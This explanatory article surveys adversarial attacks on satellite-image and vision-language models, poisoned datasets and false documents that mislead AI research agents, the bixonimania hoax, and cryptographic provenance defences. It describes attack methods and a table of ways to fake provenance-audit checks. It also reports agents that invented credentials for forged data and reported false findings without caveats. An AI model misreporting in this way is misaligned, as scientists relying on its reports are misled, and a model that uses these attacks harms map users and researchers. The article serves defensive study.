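A satellite image records the brightness of each patch of ground in several wavelength bands, some invisible to people. Software aligns the image with a map grid, and a model then labels every pixel, for example as forest, water or cropland. Comparing the labels from two dates gives a deforestation map, and comparing images from before and after a disaster gives a damage map. A pixel from the American Landsat satellites covers 30 by 30 metres, so 1,000 mislabelled pixels cover 90 hectares.

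Sartor, Salis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning tools to support deforestation monitoring in the Ivory Coast*, combined optical images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites with radar images from Sentinel-1, because clouds often hide the country from optical sensors. They also gave their models each pixel's estimated probability of being cloud. The Ivory Coast lacks forest-cover datasets, so they used an existing forest map as ground truth. A model trained this way will also learn the map's mistakes.

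An attacker can change the scene without access to a computer, but the change has to be large enough to show up in the image. A pattern of ten by ten pixels in a Landsat image would cover 9 hectares of ground. *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), which presented the first such experiments on satellite images, tested physical attacks only in computer simulations and found that they might cause errors "under certain assumptions".

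### False fires at the ground station

*Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) studies the radio link from two NASA satellites, Terra and Aqua. Their infrared readings feed a near-real-time fire map with users in more than 160 countries. NASA leaves the link unencrypted so that scientists can set up their own receivers. Nothing in the signal proves where it came from, so an attacker near a ground station could drown out the real signal with a stronger, false one.

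To create false fires, the researchers took archived 2015 readings of California, changed the infrared values at chosen places and repackaged the data in the satellite's transmission format. The data still had to pass NASA's checks. The software locates each reading by matching the visible image to a terrain map, and it accepts a hotspot as a fire only if the hotspot stands out from its surroundings and is not in water. Starting from genuine readings made these checks easier to pass. To hide fires, which was simpler, the researchers set the infrared values to a roughly uniform level, and the fires disappeared from the map.

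The researchers fed the false data into a laboratory copy of NASA's software and never transmitted it. They estimate that the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000, but they left tests with real dishes to future work. The attacker would also have to transmit at high power near the station, which makes the signal traceable. Another 168 stations can receive data from the same instruments, so operators could expose a false signal by comparing their data.

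### Tampering with the earlier image

An attacker with access to an archive can change old images as well as new ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (Yu, Xu and Ghamisi, 2026) describes attacks on six models that compare two images of a place and map what each changed area used to be and what it has become. The attacker knew the model and the correct labels, and could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

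The main score credits a changed pixel only if the model both detects the change and names the land cover correctly. Averaged over four datasets, one of them from Landsat, it fell from 62–76 to 8–11 out of 100. The score for locating changes fell much less, from 71–81 to 52–61. A map affected this way could outline many of the right areas but mislabel what happened there, which is harder to notice than a map that is obviously wrong.

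When Yu and colleagues altered only the earlier image, the score for the later date still fell by 30% to 59%, depending on the model. Tampering with an old image can therefore corrupt a map of the land as it is now, and an analyst who inspects only the new image will find nothing wrong.

### Why attacks transfer

A mapping agency may keep its model private, but it has often built that model on a public one. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad collections of data and others adapt to particular tasks. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) describes several ways to adapt them. The simplest is to freeze the encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of numerical features, and train only a small final part, called the head. The finished model is then

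*f*(*x*) = *h*(*g*(*x*)),

where *x* is the image, *g* the public encoder and *h* the private head. An attacker can download *g* and search for a small change *δ* that makes *g*(*x* + *δ*) very different from *g*(*x*). The head then receives features unlike any it saw in training and will probably choose the wrong label. The attacker needs to know nothing about *h*.

*On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, January 2025) tested this on four public ResNet and VGG models pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of general photographs. The researchers froze most of each model and retrained the last layer or last three layers to classify overhead images from two datasets. UCM has 21 classes, such as forest, harbour and runway, and AID has 30.

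The attack picks one neuron in the public model, whose output for an image is *φ*(*x*), and looks for a single pattern *δ* that minimises the average of

(*t* − *φ*(*x* + *δ*))²

over 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The target *t* lies ten standard deviations above the neuron's usual output, so the pattern drives the neuron far outside its normal range. No value in *δ* may exceed 16 of the 255 brightness steps. A stronger version drives 12 neurons at once, chosen because their outputs tend to vary together. The attacker can add the finished pattern to any image and never needs to see a satellite picture. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly before and after the stronger attack.

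| Public model | UCM, clean | UCM, attacked | AID, clean | AID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 93.2 | 11.5 | 89.7 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 94.5 | 14.4 | 90.4 | 6.8 |
| VGG11 | 90.8 | 28.3 | 89.8 | 16.1 |
| VGG19 | 91.3 | 16.8 | 87.4 | 8.9 |

The average loss was 74.7 percentage points on UCM and 80.0 on AID. (The paper gives 75.96 for UCM because of a subtraction error for VGG19.)

Bai and colleagues also tried patterns on models built from a different public model. Accuracy still fell by an average of about 39 points on UCM and 54 on AID. The paper gives 48 and 60 because its averages count the blank entry for each pattern's own model as a total loss of accuracy. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as ResNet18 and ResNet50. For the two attacked models from other families, EfficientNet and MobileNet, the losses averaged about 34 and 49 points.

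Freezing most of the victim model helps the attacker because the attacked neurons stay identical to those in the public version. Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, would make the attacker's calculation less exact, but the study did not test it. The victim models also labelled whole images rather than individual pixels. Yu and colleagues tested pixel-by-pixel mapping and found that attacks computed on one model were considerably weaker against another. They limited each change to an eighth of the size allowed in the first study, which may explain part of the difference in results.

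### Optimised fog

Changes that look like random speckle are fairly easy to remove by compressing or smoothing the image. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, April 2026) presents FogFool, a method that hides the changes in artificial fog instead. FogFool generates a fog pattern with Perlin noise, a technique that computer artists use to draw clouds and smoke. It then adjusts the fog over 20 rounds to mislead a classifier, smoothing it after each round so that it still looks like fog.

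When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, FogFool changed the predicted class of 96.8% of the UCM images that the model had classified correctly, and 99.96% of those in NWPU, a larger dataset. To test the attack on unknown models, the researchers computed the fog on three models and tried it on five others. It succeeded on 51.6% of the UCM images and 83.7% of the NWPU images. The best rival method reached 50.6% and 76.3%, so fog had a clear advantage only on NWPU. The attacker still knew a lot about the five target models, since the other three had learned from the same dataset, whereas Bai and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew much less.

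The final image is 60% fog and 40% original picture, so the change is visible. Zhuang and colleagues judged for themselves whether the fog looked realistic and did not ask image analysts. A mapping system that screens out cloudy pixels might discard such an image, and the fog would not appear in a radar image of the same place. Nobody could arrange real fog this precisely, so the attacker still has to alter the image file.

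FogFool's fog withstood smoothing well, still succeeding against one model 68.3% of the time, compared with less than 24% for two standard attacks. JPEG compression was a better defence, cutting FogFool's success rate against ResNet50 from 96.6% to 30.1%, about the same as one of the standard attacks.

### Captions for the wrong place

Some newer systems, called vision-language models, describe satellite images or answer questions about them. They usually combine a language model with an image encoder, which is often CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions, or a similar model. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, July 2026) presents an attack that exploits this reliance on CLIP-like encoders. The attacker has five public versions of CLIP but no access to the victim model.

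The attacker chooses a second picture, such as a car park, and alters a picture of a residential area until the CLIP encoders produce similar features for both. The method matches both the overall features of the two pictures and those of the small patches that matter most. It runs for 300 rounds and changes no colour value by more than 16 steps. In one example, the attacked models described houses as parked cars.

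An attack counted as successful if a language model gave the captions of the altered picture and the chosen picture a similarity score above 0.5. In the two main tests, attacks succeeded 50.0% and 70.6% of the time against GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. Against GeoChat and TeoChat, two models built for satellite images, they succeeded between 70.8% and 75.0% of the time. The threshold is fairly loose, so a successful attack did not always produce the exact description the attacker wanted, but unaltered pictures never passed it.

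A shift of 16 steps is about 6% of the brightness range and could show as faint texture on water or bare soil, although Fu and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible. The texture would be easy to miss at normal size, which makes these pictures more plausible than FogFool's. The attacker also needs less information about the victim, so this attack has the most realistic assumptions of the attacks on image files.

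### Ordinary damage and chosen damage

*REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, May 2025) measures how well models for satellite and aerial images perform when the images are accidentally damaged. It covers six tasks and twelve kinds of corruption, including cloud, haze, noise, blur, compression, missing strips and rotation, most of them graded on five levels of severity or a similar scale.

In scene classification, models that learned by filling in hidden parts of images lost 12 to 29 percentage points of accuracy on average. Models trained to match images with text lost 5 to 8 points, and those that include a language model lost 4 to 5. Motion blur reduced accuracy the most. One model, RVSA, classified 84.6% of clean images correctly, but 77.3% with cloud, 32.5% with random noise and 23.5% with motion blur.

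A model can lose more accuracy than another on damaged images and still map them better. When the models labelled individual pixels, ScaleMAE fell from 68.9 to 60.0 on a standard score of overlap with the true map, while the model with the smallest drop fell from 51.4 to 46.3.

REOBench calculates a model's loss as

*A*(clean) − average of *A*(*c*) over the corruptions *c*,

where *A* is the model's accuracy. The corruptions are the same for every model. To measure resistance to an attacker, one would have to replace the average with the lowest accuracy that any change within the attack budget can cause, and search for that change separately for each model. If a harmful pattern is one in a billion, random noise will almost never produce it, but an attacker who follows the model's gradient can go straight towards it.

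Changes chosen by an attacker can shift a model's output much further than random changes of the same size because an image has so many pixels. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values. If a model simply added these values with equal weights, the attacker's changes would shift its output about 390 times as far as typical random changes.

In FogFool, unoptimised fog at the density used in the attack left most models with more than 90% of their normal accuracy. Twenty rounds of optimisation raised the failure rate to nearly 100%, even though they can change a pixel's brightness by only about 10 of 255 steps, apart from the effect of smoothing. Almost all the damage therefore came from these small adjustments rather than the fog.

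GeoChat lost only 1.8 points on REOBench's 100-point caption score under ordinary image corruption, but GeoThreat's attacks on it succeeded 72% to 75% of the time. The datasets and scoring differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the small loss under ordinary corruption did not indicate how vulnerable GeoChat was to attack. Li and colleagues did not include Sentinel-2 images, radar or change detection, all of which are important for environmental maps.

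### From test images to real maps

An attacker who can replace a file may not need any of these methods. To hide a newly cleared forest, they could substitute last year's image, which would probably fool any model and most people. Subtle changes are more useful when someone will look at the image but leave the labelling to the model, or when a crude substitution would fail a check against other records. A signed record of the file's history, attached to the file, could expose either kind of alteration.

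The test images are also simpler than much of the data behind real maps. Even the Landsat images in Yu and colleagues' study had only three colour bands. An attacker targeting a system like the one for the Ivory Coast would have to keep optical and radar images consistent with each other. They would also have to alter later images, because a forest that disappears from the map and returns at the next satellite pass would look suspicious. Later images offer less protection for damage maps, since rescuers may have to act on the first usable image.

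No one is publicly known to have corrupted an operational land-cover, deforestation, fire or damage map by any of these methods. However, Via Satellite (2024) reported that Earth observation satellites had experienced radio interference over conflict zones, and the head of Capella Space, which operates radar satellites, said it had affected the company's imaging data. Interference can make an image unusable, but putting a convincing false fire on a map requires control over the data.

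## Corrupted datasets and papers used by AI research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches for data, runs analyses and writes up findings with little supervision. A scientist can ask one how immigration affects birth rates and receive a finished report with graphs and references. If the agent uses a falsified dataset, the scientist may publish a false result without having looked at the data.

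### How an agent picks up false data

The agent turns the question into search terms and sends them to data repositories such as GitHub, Kaggle, Hugging Face and the Open Science Framework. Each repository returns a list of datasets with descriptions and usually a sign of popularity, such as a download count. The agent downloads the ones that look relevant, reads the README file (a short guide to the data), writes code to analyse the numbers, and interprets the results using published papers.

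These repositories accept uploads from almost anyone and do little moderation. In indirect data poisoning, an attacker uploads a falsified copy of a genuine dataset and waits for agents to find it. The attacker needs no access to the agent, because the agent fetches the data itself. The false dataset can mislead even an agent whose model was trained only on sound text. The attack differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands to the agent in a web page or document. A falsified dataset contains only numbers and a description of them, so a filter that looks for hidden commands won't detect it.

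Bálint Gyevnár, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University describe the attack in *Distributed Denial of Science* and see a precedent in the tobacco industry. An employee of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". Companies that wanted favorable research used to fund studies, hire ghostwriters and recruit academics to sign the papers. With indirect poisoning, honest scientists would produce the false results without being paid, and each result would look like an independent finding. Nobody has yet observed such an attack outside an experiment.

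### The 450-run experiment

Gyevnár and colleagues chose five disputed social questions and a genuine dataset for each, ranging from 594 rows to 4.3 million. They made two falsified versions of each dataset, supporting opposite findings, and uploaded only one at a time. Each version came with a README file and a data-loading script that supported its false finding.

| Topic | Genuine data | Main falsification | The two false findings |
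|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring discrimination | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has barely changed | Invented studies dated after 2021 | The gap is growing, or shrinking |
| Immigration and fertility in the EU and UK | No strong correlation | Altered values | Immigration goes with much lower fertility, or much higher |
| Generative AI and motivation | People who use AI for one task are less motivated in the next | Altered motivation scores | AI use raises motivation, or lowers it even more |
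| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | The stop rate for Black drivers has stayed about the same | Invented records from 2018 to 2024 | The rate is falling, or rising |
| Self-driving car safety in California | Self-driving cars have fewer accidents by raw count | Invented mileage and accidents, altered severity labels | Self-driving cars are more dangerous than human drivers, or safer |

Testing opposite findings was a good precaution, because if the attack had worked in only one direction, the agents might just have been following their models' existing bias toward one finding. False results appeared in 58.2% of runs with one set of versions and 60.4% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

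The three agents were Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. One researcher falsified the data, and another independently wrote three prompts per topic. The minimal prompt was a single neutral sentence, the targeted prompt added some guidance on what to examine, and the critical prompt asked for a sceptical analysis of methods and earlier findings. None of the prompts mentioned a dataset. Five repetitions of every combination made 450 runs.

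The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84.22% of runs. The attack fully succeeded in 49.56%, meaning false results appeared and the agent raised no caveat. In another 9.78%, the agent reported false results but added a caveat or noticed that something was wrong. The scoring slightly favored the attacker, because a run could count as a full success if the analysis included false statistics, even if the written conclusion did not rely on them.

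False conclusions appeared in 61.3% of runs with the minimal prompt and 26.7% with the critical one. Most of this improvement came after agents had downloaded the false data, often because the agent judged the data unsuitable for the methods that the prompt asked for. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the difference to agents that never downloaded the data. Some of these agents searched for a term as broad as "fertility" and got too many results, while others used such narrow terms that they missed the dataset. But downloads fell only from 90.7% to 76.7%, which would account for about 9 of the 35 percentage points.

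Agents hardly ever recognised the forgery. They flagged a problem in 27 of the 450 runs (6%), but blamed poor methods or a reporting error in 23 of those and identified deliberate manipulation in only four. The critical prompt did not reliably improve detection, so its benefit was partly luck. An agent that discards false data as statistically unsuitable may accept a better-designed forgery.

Gemini was the most vulnerable agent. Attacks fully succeeded in 62.0% of its runs, compared with 55.3% for Claude and 31.3% for Codex. Codex also flagged problems most often, in 11.3% of runs, compared with 4.7% for Claude and 2.0% for Gemini. By topic, the rate of full attack success ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation.

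Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that agents resisted better on self-driving cars and fertility because the prompts for those topics warned about problems such as incompatible reporting rules. On AI and motivation, the research is new and its findings are mixed, so a model has little prior knowledge that could contradict the data. This is plausible, but the topics also had different prompts and, except for two on the Open Science Framework, different hosting sites. Five topics are too few to separate these influences.

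### From altered scores to a written finding

The genuine motivation dataset came from a published experiment in which people who worked with generative AI performed better on that task but felt less motivated during a later task without it. The attacker changed the motivation scores these people gave for the later task.

Such a change can reverse a finding without making the numbers look strange. Suppose the AI users rated their motivation at 4.0 out of 7 on average and everyone else at 4.5, so the apparent effect of AI is −0.5. If the attacker adds 1 to every AI user's score, the apparent effect becomes +0.5. As long as no score exceeds 7, the spread within each group stays the same, so the false effect is exactly as statistically significant as the true one.

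The attacker wrote a README file that criticised the original study's methods and described improvements in data collection that had never taken place, then posted the file on the Open Science Framework under a pseudonym. When an honest user asked an agent to research how generative AI affects motivation in later tasks, the agent searched the repositories, downloaded the false version and calculated the effect from the altered scores.

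An agent that found both versions could have exposed the forgery by comparing them. In some runs, agents instead used the attacker's criticisms to question the genuine data and accepted the false version. Other agents gave the false data credentials it did not have. One wrote that the data came from a preregistered study, one whose researchers publish their plan in advance, although nobody had claimed this. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper had cited the false dataset, when the paper had cited the original.

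Agents also explained surprising results after the fact by combining real literature with the attacker's description. A scientist checking such a report would find that many of its references were real. On this topic, the attack fully succeeded in 62 of 90 runs.

### Agents that find the right evidence and ignore it

AI research agents can reach false conclusions even when they have good evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and added them to the agents' search results. They tested two open-source agent systems, each with three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. No report adopted the false conclusion when the search results contained no false document, but an average of 54.7% did when they contained one.

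The models could recognise these documents as false when asked. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search all classified it as misleading, and those five included the three that powered the open-source agents. Those three models then adopted the false conclusions while doing research. An agent in the middle of writing a long report may never switch to the separate task of checking claims.

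The position of the false document in the search results had little effect on whether agents adopted its conclusion. In one comparison, they adopted it in 66.2% of reports when the document was near the top and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. An attacker would therefore gain little by moving the document from tenth place to first, provided that agents see it in either position.

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 questions that pairs true records with a false summary that contradicts them. One question asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document gives the answer, but an agent can work it out by combining the certificate and delivery records. A second set of records leads to the same answer. The researchers left all the true records in place and added a short trade review that named the wrong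 supplier.

Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. In a different agent system, GPT-5.4 lost 48 percentage points instead of 66, so the software around a model affects how easily a false document misleads it.

Agents searched less once they had seen a ready-made answer. *DRNOISE* includes a simple model of this. Suppose an agent needs *m* more searches to disprove the false summary, and has a probability *s* of stopping before each one. Even if it always answers correctly after finding the disproof, it gives the false answer with probability

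1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, that is 67%. The same agent could answer every question correctly when there was no false summary. Early stopping explains only some of the failures, because some agents had already retrieved decisive counterevidence and still gave the false answer. General instructions to verify sources helped in both studies but did not solve the problem.

### A sceptical persona and a provenance audit

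Gyevnár and colleagues ran a second experiment of 450 runs to test two defences that any user can add to an agent's instructions. For the first defence, they told the agent to behave as an honest, rigorous and critical scientist. For the second, they added a provenance audit, a set of five checks that the agent must carry out separately and combine into a risk rating for each dataset. They used the same falsified datasets as before, and used the minimal prompt throughout because the attack had worked best with it.

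| Condition | Agent used the false data | False results appeared, with or without a caveat | Agent flagged a problem | At least one of three agents flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.0% | 77.3% | 8.0% | 20.0% |
| Scientist persona | 80.7% | 55.3% | 30.7% | 72.0% |
| Persona and audit | 40.0% | 8.7% | 77.3% | 96.0% |

The attack still fully succeeded in 16.67% of runs with the persona. The persona made agents more careful about their conclusions, but they went on analysing the false data almost as often as before. With the audit, the attack never fully succeeded in 150 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of full success of up to about 2%.

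Even with the audit, agents analysed the false data in 40% of runs. Most of these runs did no harm to the final report, because the agents later rejected the data or left the results out. In 8.7% of all audited runs, the report included false results with a caveat or a note that something was wrong. A reader who copies a number from such a report without the caveat will still spread the false result.

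Running several agents and comparing their warnings was surprisingly effective. The agents had different weaknesses. In the second experiment, Claude fully identified the manipulation in 63% of runs on AI and motivation but only 30% of those on hiring, while Codex did best on hiring. Three agents with only the persona together caught nearly as many forgeries as a single agent with the audit. Using three agents takes three times the computing and probably produces more false alarms, since any one agent can raise one. The audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, each because of real oddities in the data.

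### Which checks an attacker could fake

Each of the five checks has a weakness that a better-prepared attacker could exploit. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that people can easily inflate the popularity figures, but they did not test an attacker who knew about the audit.

| Check | What the agent does | How an attacker could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that cite the data | Looks for at least one credible publication that uses the dataset | Plant a preprint, or wait for a misled scientist to publish |
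| Signs of popularity | Looks at downloads, stars and similar figures | Download the data repeatedly or create fake accounts |
| Statistical anomalies | Calculates ranges, averages and similar figures | Run the same calculations before uploading |
| Comparison with related datasets | Compares scale, distributions and structure | Falsify years or places that no other dataset covers, or upload several matching forgeries |
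| Warning about poisoning | Considers whether someone may have manipulated the data | Give an innocent explanation in the README |

Popularity is the easiest signal to fake. All of the four repositories except GitHub count an owner's own downloads. Simple statistical checks catch careless forgeries, such as impossible values or numbers spread too evenly, but not values that an attacker has swapped between rows.

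Comparison with other datasets is the hardest check to defeat, because the attacker cannot remove genuine data from other people's accounts. It also had the strongest link to a high-risk rating. In a statistical model of the audits, a worse score for consistency with other datasets multiplied the odds of a high-risk rating by about 648, compared with 145 for statistical anomalies, 33 for missing papers and 30 for low popularity. If a dataset had a 1% chance of a high-risk rating, multiplying the odds by 648 would raise that chance to 87%, while multiplying them by 30 would raise it to 23%.

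These figures show how the agents weighed the checks, but they don't measure how accurate each check is. The same agent produced the five scores and then combined them into the rating that the scores were supposed to predict. Finding out which check exposes forgeries would require removing the checks one at a time and counting the false datasets that got through.

The comparison is also weakest where users most want new data, because there may be no related dataset to compare against. The genuine Philadelphia records end in 2018 and the genuine hiring data in 2021, and the attacker filled in the later years. The audit cannot establish who made the measurements, which would require the cryptographic records that some researchers have proposed.

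If a research agent records each step of its work, a second agent can check that work afterwards. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that stores such a record, whose developers used audit agents to prevent test data from leaking into an analysis and to catch forbidden downloads. A record like this would show which dataset a suspect finding came from, but not whether the data were genuine.

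### How far the 450 runs apply to real research

To avoid spreading false data, Gyevnár and colleagues kept their forgeries in private repositories and altered the sites' responses so that the forgeries looked public to the agents. They also wrote the search tool that connected the agents to all four repositories, and told the agents to use it before searching elsewhere. According to the logs, every run searched all four. A real agent might search only one, or none, so the 84% download rate is probably higher than an attacker could expect from a single upload. In spot checks without the instruction to use the tool first, agents still looked for datasets on their own. The experimental attacker also didn't try to raise the forgeries' search rankings, though a real one might.

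A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the runs. Its scores agreed well with a human's on a random tenth of them, so scoring errors are unlikely to change the overall results. It is less certain whether the results apply to other subjects, because all five topics are contested social questions and all the data are tables. A model might reject false results more often in physics or established medicine, where its knowledge is much firmer. But few users could recognise a forgery in a specialised table of river chemistry, and the model may have as little knowledge of that river as it had of AI and motivation.

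Newer models have since replaced all three that Gyevnár and colleagues tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the newer ones. In the experiments with false documents, models failed to use abilities they already had, so a more capable model would not necessarily compare datasets more thoroughly without being told to.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens, to test how AI handles false papers on the open internet. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began in early 2024 and published two blog posts on Medium and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature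 on 7 April 2026.

The team made the papers absurd on purpose. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". In one of the preprints, *Bixonimania* (2024), the participants are "fifty made-up individuals", and the funding comes from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The supposed blue light has a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. The phrase "made-up" appears only in the body of the paper. To recognise the hoax from the abstract alone, a person or program would have needed to notice the wrong wavelengths, or the skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

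In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of the questions named the disease, which makes a false answer more likely, but others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that when she described symptoms, the disease came up only after she had ruled out more common explanations, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned her screen use.

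She designed the experiment to follow false information into the web archives that developers use for training, but the dates suggest that it reached the first answers by a faster route. The April answers cannot have come from the preprint with the made-up individuals, which went online on 6 May. The blog posts were only weeks or months old, and training a new model usually takes longer than that. Chatbots that search the web while answering could have found the posts immediately, the same way a research agent finds a new dataset.

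Human researchers also accepted the disease as real. Three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints in Cureus, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). Cureus retracted their paper on 30 March 2026. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, three days after the Nature report and almost two years after posting it.

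OpenAI replied that its newer models are more reliable. They may be, but asking them about bixonimania can no longer show this, because the disease now has a Wikipedia page that identifies it as a hoax. A chatbot can give the right answer without being any better at recognising false papers, so a fair test would need a new invented disease.

### How citations make false data look credible

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the Cureus paper made the disease seem more real to the chatbots, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it by name. This is her impression, not a measured effect, but the same could happen with datasets. Someone could publish false data, a second person could cite it, and the citation would then count as evidence that the data are sound.

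The error is counting copies as independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a study is four times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. One supportive study raises the chance to about 31%, and three independent ones raise it to 88%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the chance should stay at 31%, but a reader who doesn't trace the sources will believe it is 88%.

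The attacker can start the loop alone by citing invented papers. The reference list in *Bixonimania* includes three supposed papers from 2023 and 2024 with the disease in their titles. Osmanovic Thunström's team had invented the disease, so these papers must be invented too, but they make the field look established.

Honest scientists could carry out the later steps of an attack that starts with a poisoned dataset. An agent analyses the false data, and its user publishes the result. A later agent runs a provenance audit, finds a credible paper that uses the dataset, and gives the dataset a better score. Downloads by agents can also make the dataset look more popular and raise its search ranking. Two of the five checks would then favour the forged dataset without any further work by the attacker.

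The number of documents supporting a claim may matter less to agents than where they appear. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, adding more false documents after the first did not consistently increase the damage, but the source's apparent authority and style made a difference. If so, the dangerous point in the loop is when a false claim moves from a blog or anonymous upload into a journal or policy document. Fabricated citations have already appeared in policy documents.

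An agent or a reviewer can break the loop by tracing each citation to the original measurements and counting the separate sets of measurements. For the Cureus paper, this would have meant reading the preprint as far as the study design, where the made-up individuals appear.

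## Recording and verifying where data came from

Cryptographic records created early enough can show who supplied a dataset and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the original measurements were correct.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and trial and error would take around 10⁷⁷ attempts. Comparing hashes can therefore reveal changes that statistical checks can miss, such as two swapped values in a ten-year record.

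The user has to get the correct hash from somewhere the attacker cannot change it, because someone who replaces a file on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. Digital signatures remove the need to obtain a trusted hash for each file. The source uses a private key to compute a signature from the file, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check signatures but not to create them. Users still need a trustworthy copy of the public key, but that one key works for every file the source signs.

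A message authentication code is a shorter alternative that uses one secret key shared by the sender and receiver. Anyone who can check such a code can also forge one, so only the receiver can rely on it as evidence of who sent the data.

Weather balloons carry instrument packages called radiosondes, which send readings to the ground by radio. More than 800 sites launch over 400,000 of them a year. According to *Radiosonde message authentication*, a paper from the radiosonde maker Vaisala, the messages have historically had checksums to catch transmission errors but no protection against forgery. In 2023, the security researcher Paz Hameiri demonstrated this weakness by altering and retransmitting messages in real time. Hameiri said the equipment cost less than $100 and had a range of up to 100 km.

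Vaisala recommends an authentication code rather than a digital signature. Before each launch, the ground station gives the radiosonde a new random key, which it discards after the flight. Vaisala prefers the code partly because it is shorter: it is 32 bytes and can be cut to 8, while Ed25519, a common type of signature, needs 64. Vaisala also objects to signatures because anyone who finds a fallen radiosonde might extract its private key. This is a serious problem if a station keeps the same keys for a month or a year, as it might in the scheme Vaisala considers, but a new pair for each flight would largely remove it. Only the ground station can check an authentication code, so an archive or a modeller must trust the station unless it adds its own signature before passing the data on.

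### From a signed reading to a training file

Suppose 10,000 weather stations each send an hourly reading to an archive, and a modeller later downloads ten years of readings from a copy of the archive on another website.

1. **The station signs.** Each message contains the station's identifier, the date and hour, a running number and the temperature. The station signs the whole message, and the archive checks the signature on arrival.
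2. **The archive builds a hash tree.** It hashes each of the day's 240,000 signed readings, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 18 rounds, because 2¹⁸ is the first power of two above 240,000.
3. **The archive adds the root to a public log.** If *R*₍d₎ is the root for day *d*, the new log entry is *L*₍d₎ = *H*(*L*₍d−1₎ ‖ *R*₍d₎), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.
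4. **The modeller checks the copy.** The modeller rebuilds each day's tree from the downloaded readings and compares its root with the one in the log. The roots for ten years take up only about 117 kilobytes.

The tree also lets a user check one reading without having the other 239,999. To recalculate the root from that reading's hash, the user needs only the 18 neighbouring hashes on the way up, which take up 576 bytes.

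Each log entry depends on all the earlier ones, so changing an old root changes every entry after it. The archive could still rewrite its history by recalculating the whole log, so outsiders have to keep copies of recent entries, which wouldn't match the rewritten version. If the archive finds a mistake, it adds a correction and leaves the original entry in place.

| What happens | Does a check fail? | Why |
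|---|---|---|
| Someone changes a reading on its way to the archive | Yes | The signature no longer fits the message |
| Someone sends yesterday's reading again as today's | Yes | The signed message contains the date and running number |
| An archive employee alters an old reading | Yes | The day's root no longer matches outsiders' copies of the log |
| A website swaps values in the training copy | Yes | The modeller calculates a different root |
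| Someone signs and uploads a forged dataset | Only if the user expects a particular signer | The signature is valid, but it belongs to the forger |
| A thief uses the station's private key | No, until the station reports the theft | The thief's signatures are valid |
| Staff move a barometer and leave the old height in the software | No | The station signs its own mistake |
| Someone heats the thermometer | No | The station signs the false temperature |

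With the heated thermometer, all the modeller can prove is that the false temperature is exactly what the station sent.

Old data are another gap. ERA5 uses observations back to 1940, and nobody signed the early ones at the time. An archive can hash its old files today, which will expose any later change but can't show whether the files were altered before then.

### Recording what people did to the data

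A modeller who trains on ERA5 cannot check the stations' signatures, because data assimilation has blended their readings into a grid. Even a harmless conversion to another format changes a file's hash. Each legitimate processing step therefore needs a record that connects the old file to the new one.

W3C PROV, a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, provides a common way to write these records. It describes a history using entities (such as files), activities that use or produce them, and agents responsible for the activities. For the team that replaced missing sea temperatures with zeros, the original ERA5 file and the prepared training file would be entities, the replacement would be an activity, and the team would be the agent. If the record also included the hashes of both files and the version of the program, a later user could see where the zeros came from.

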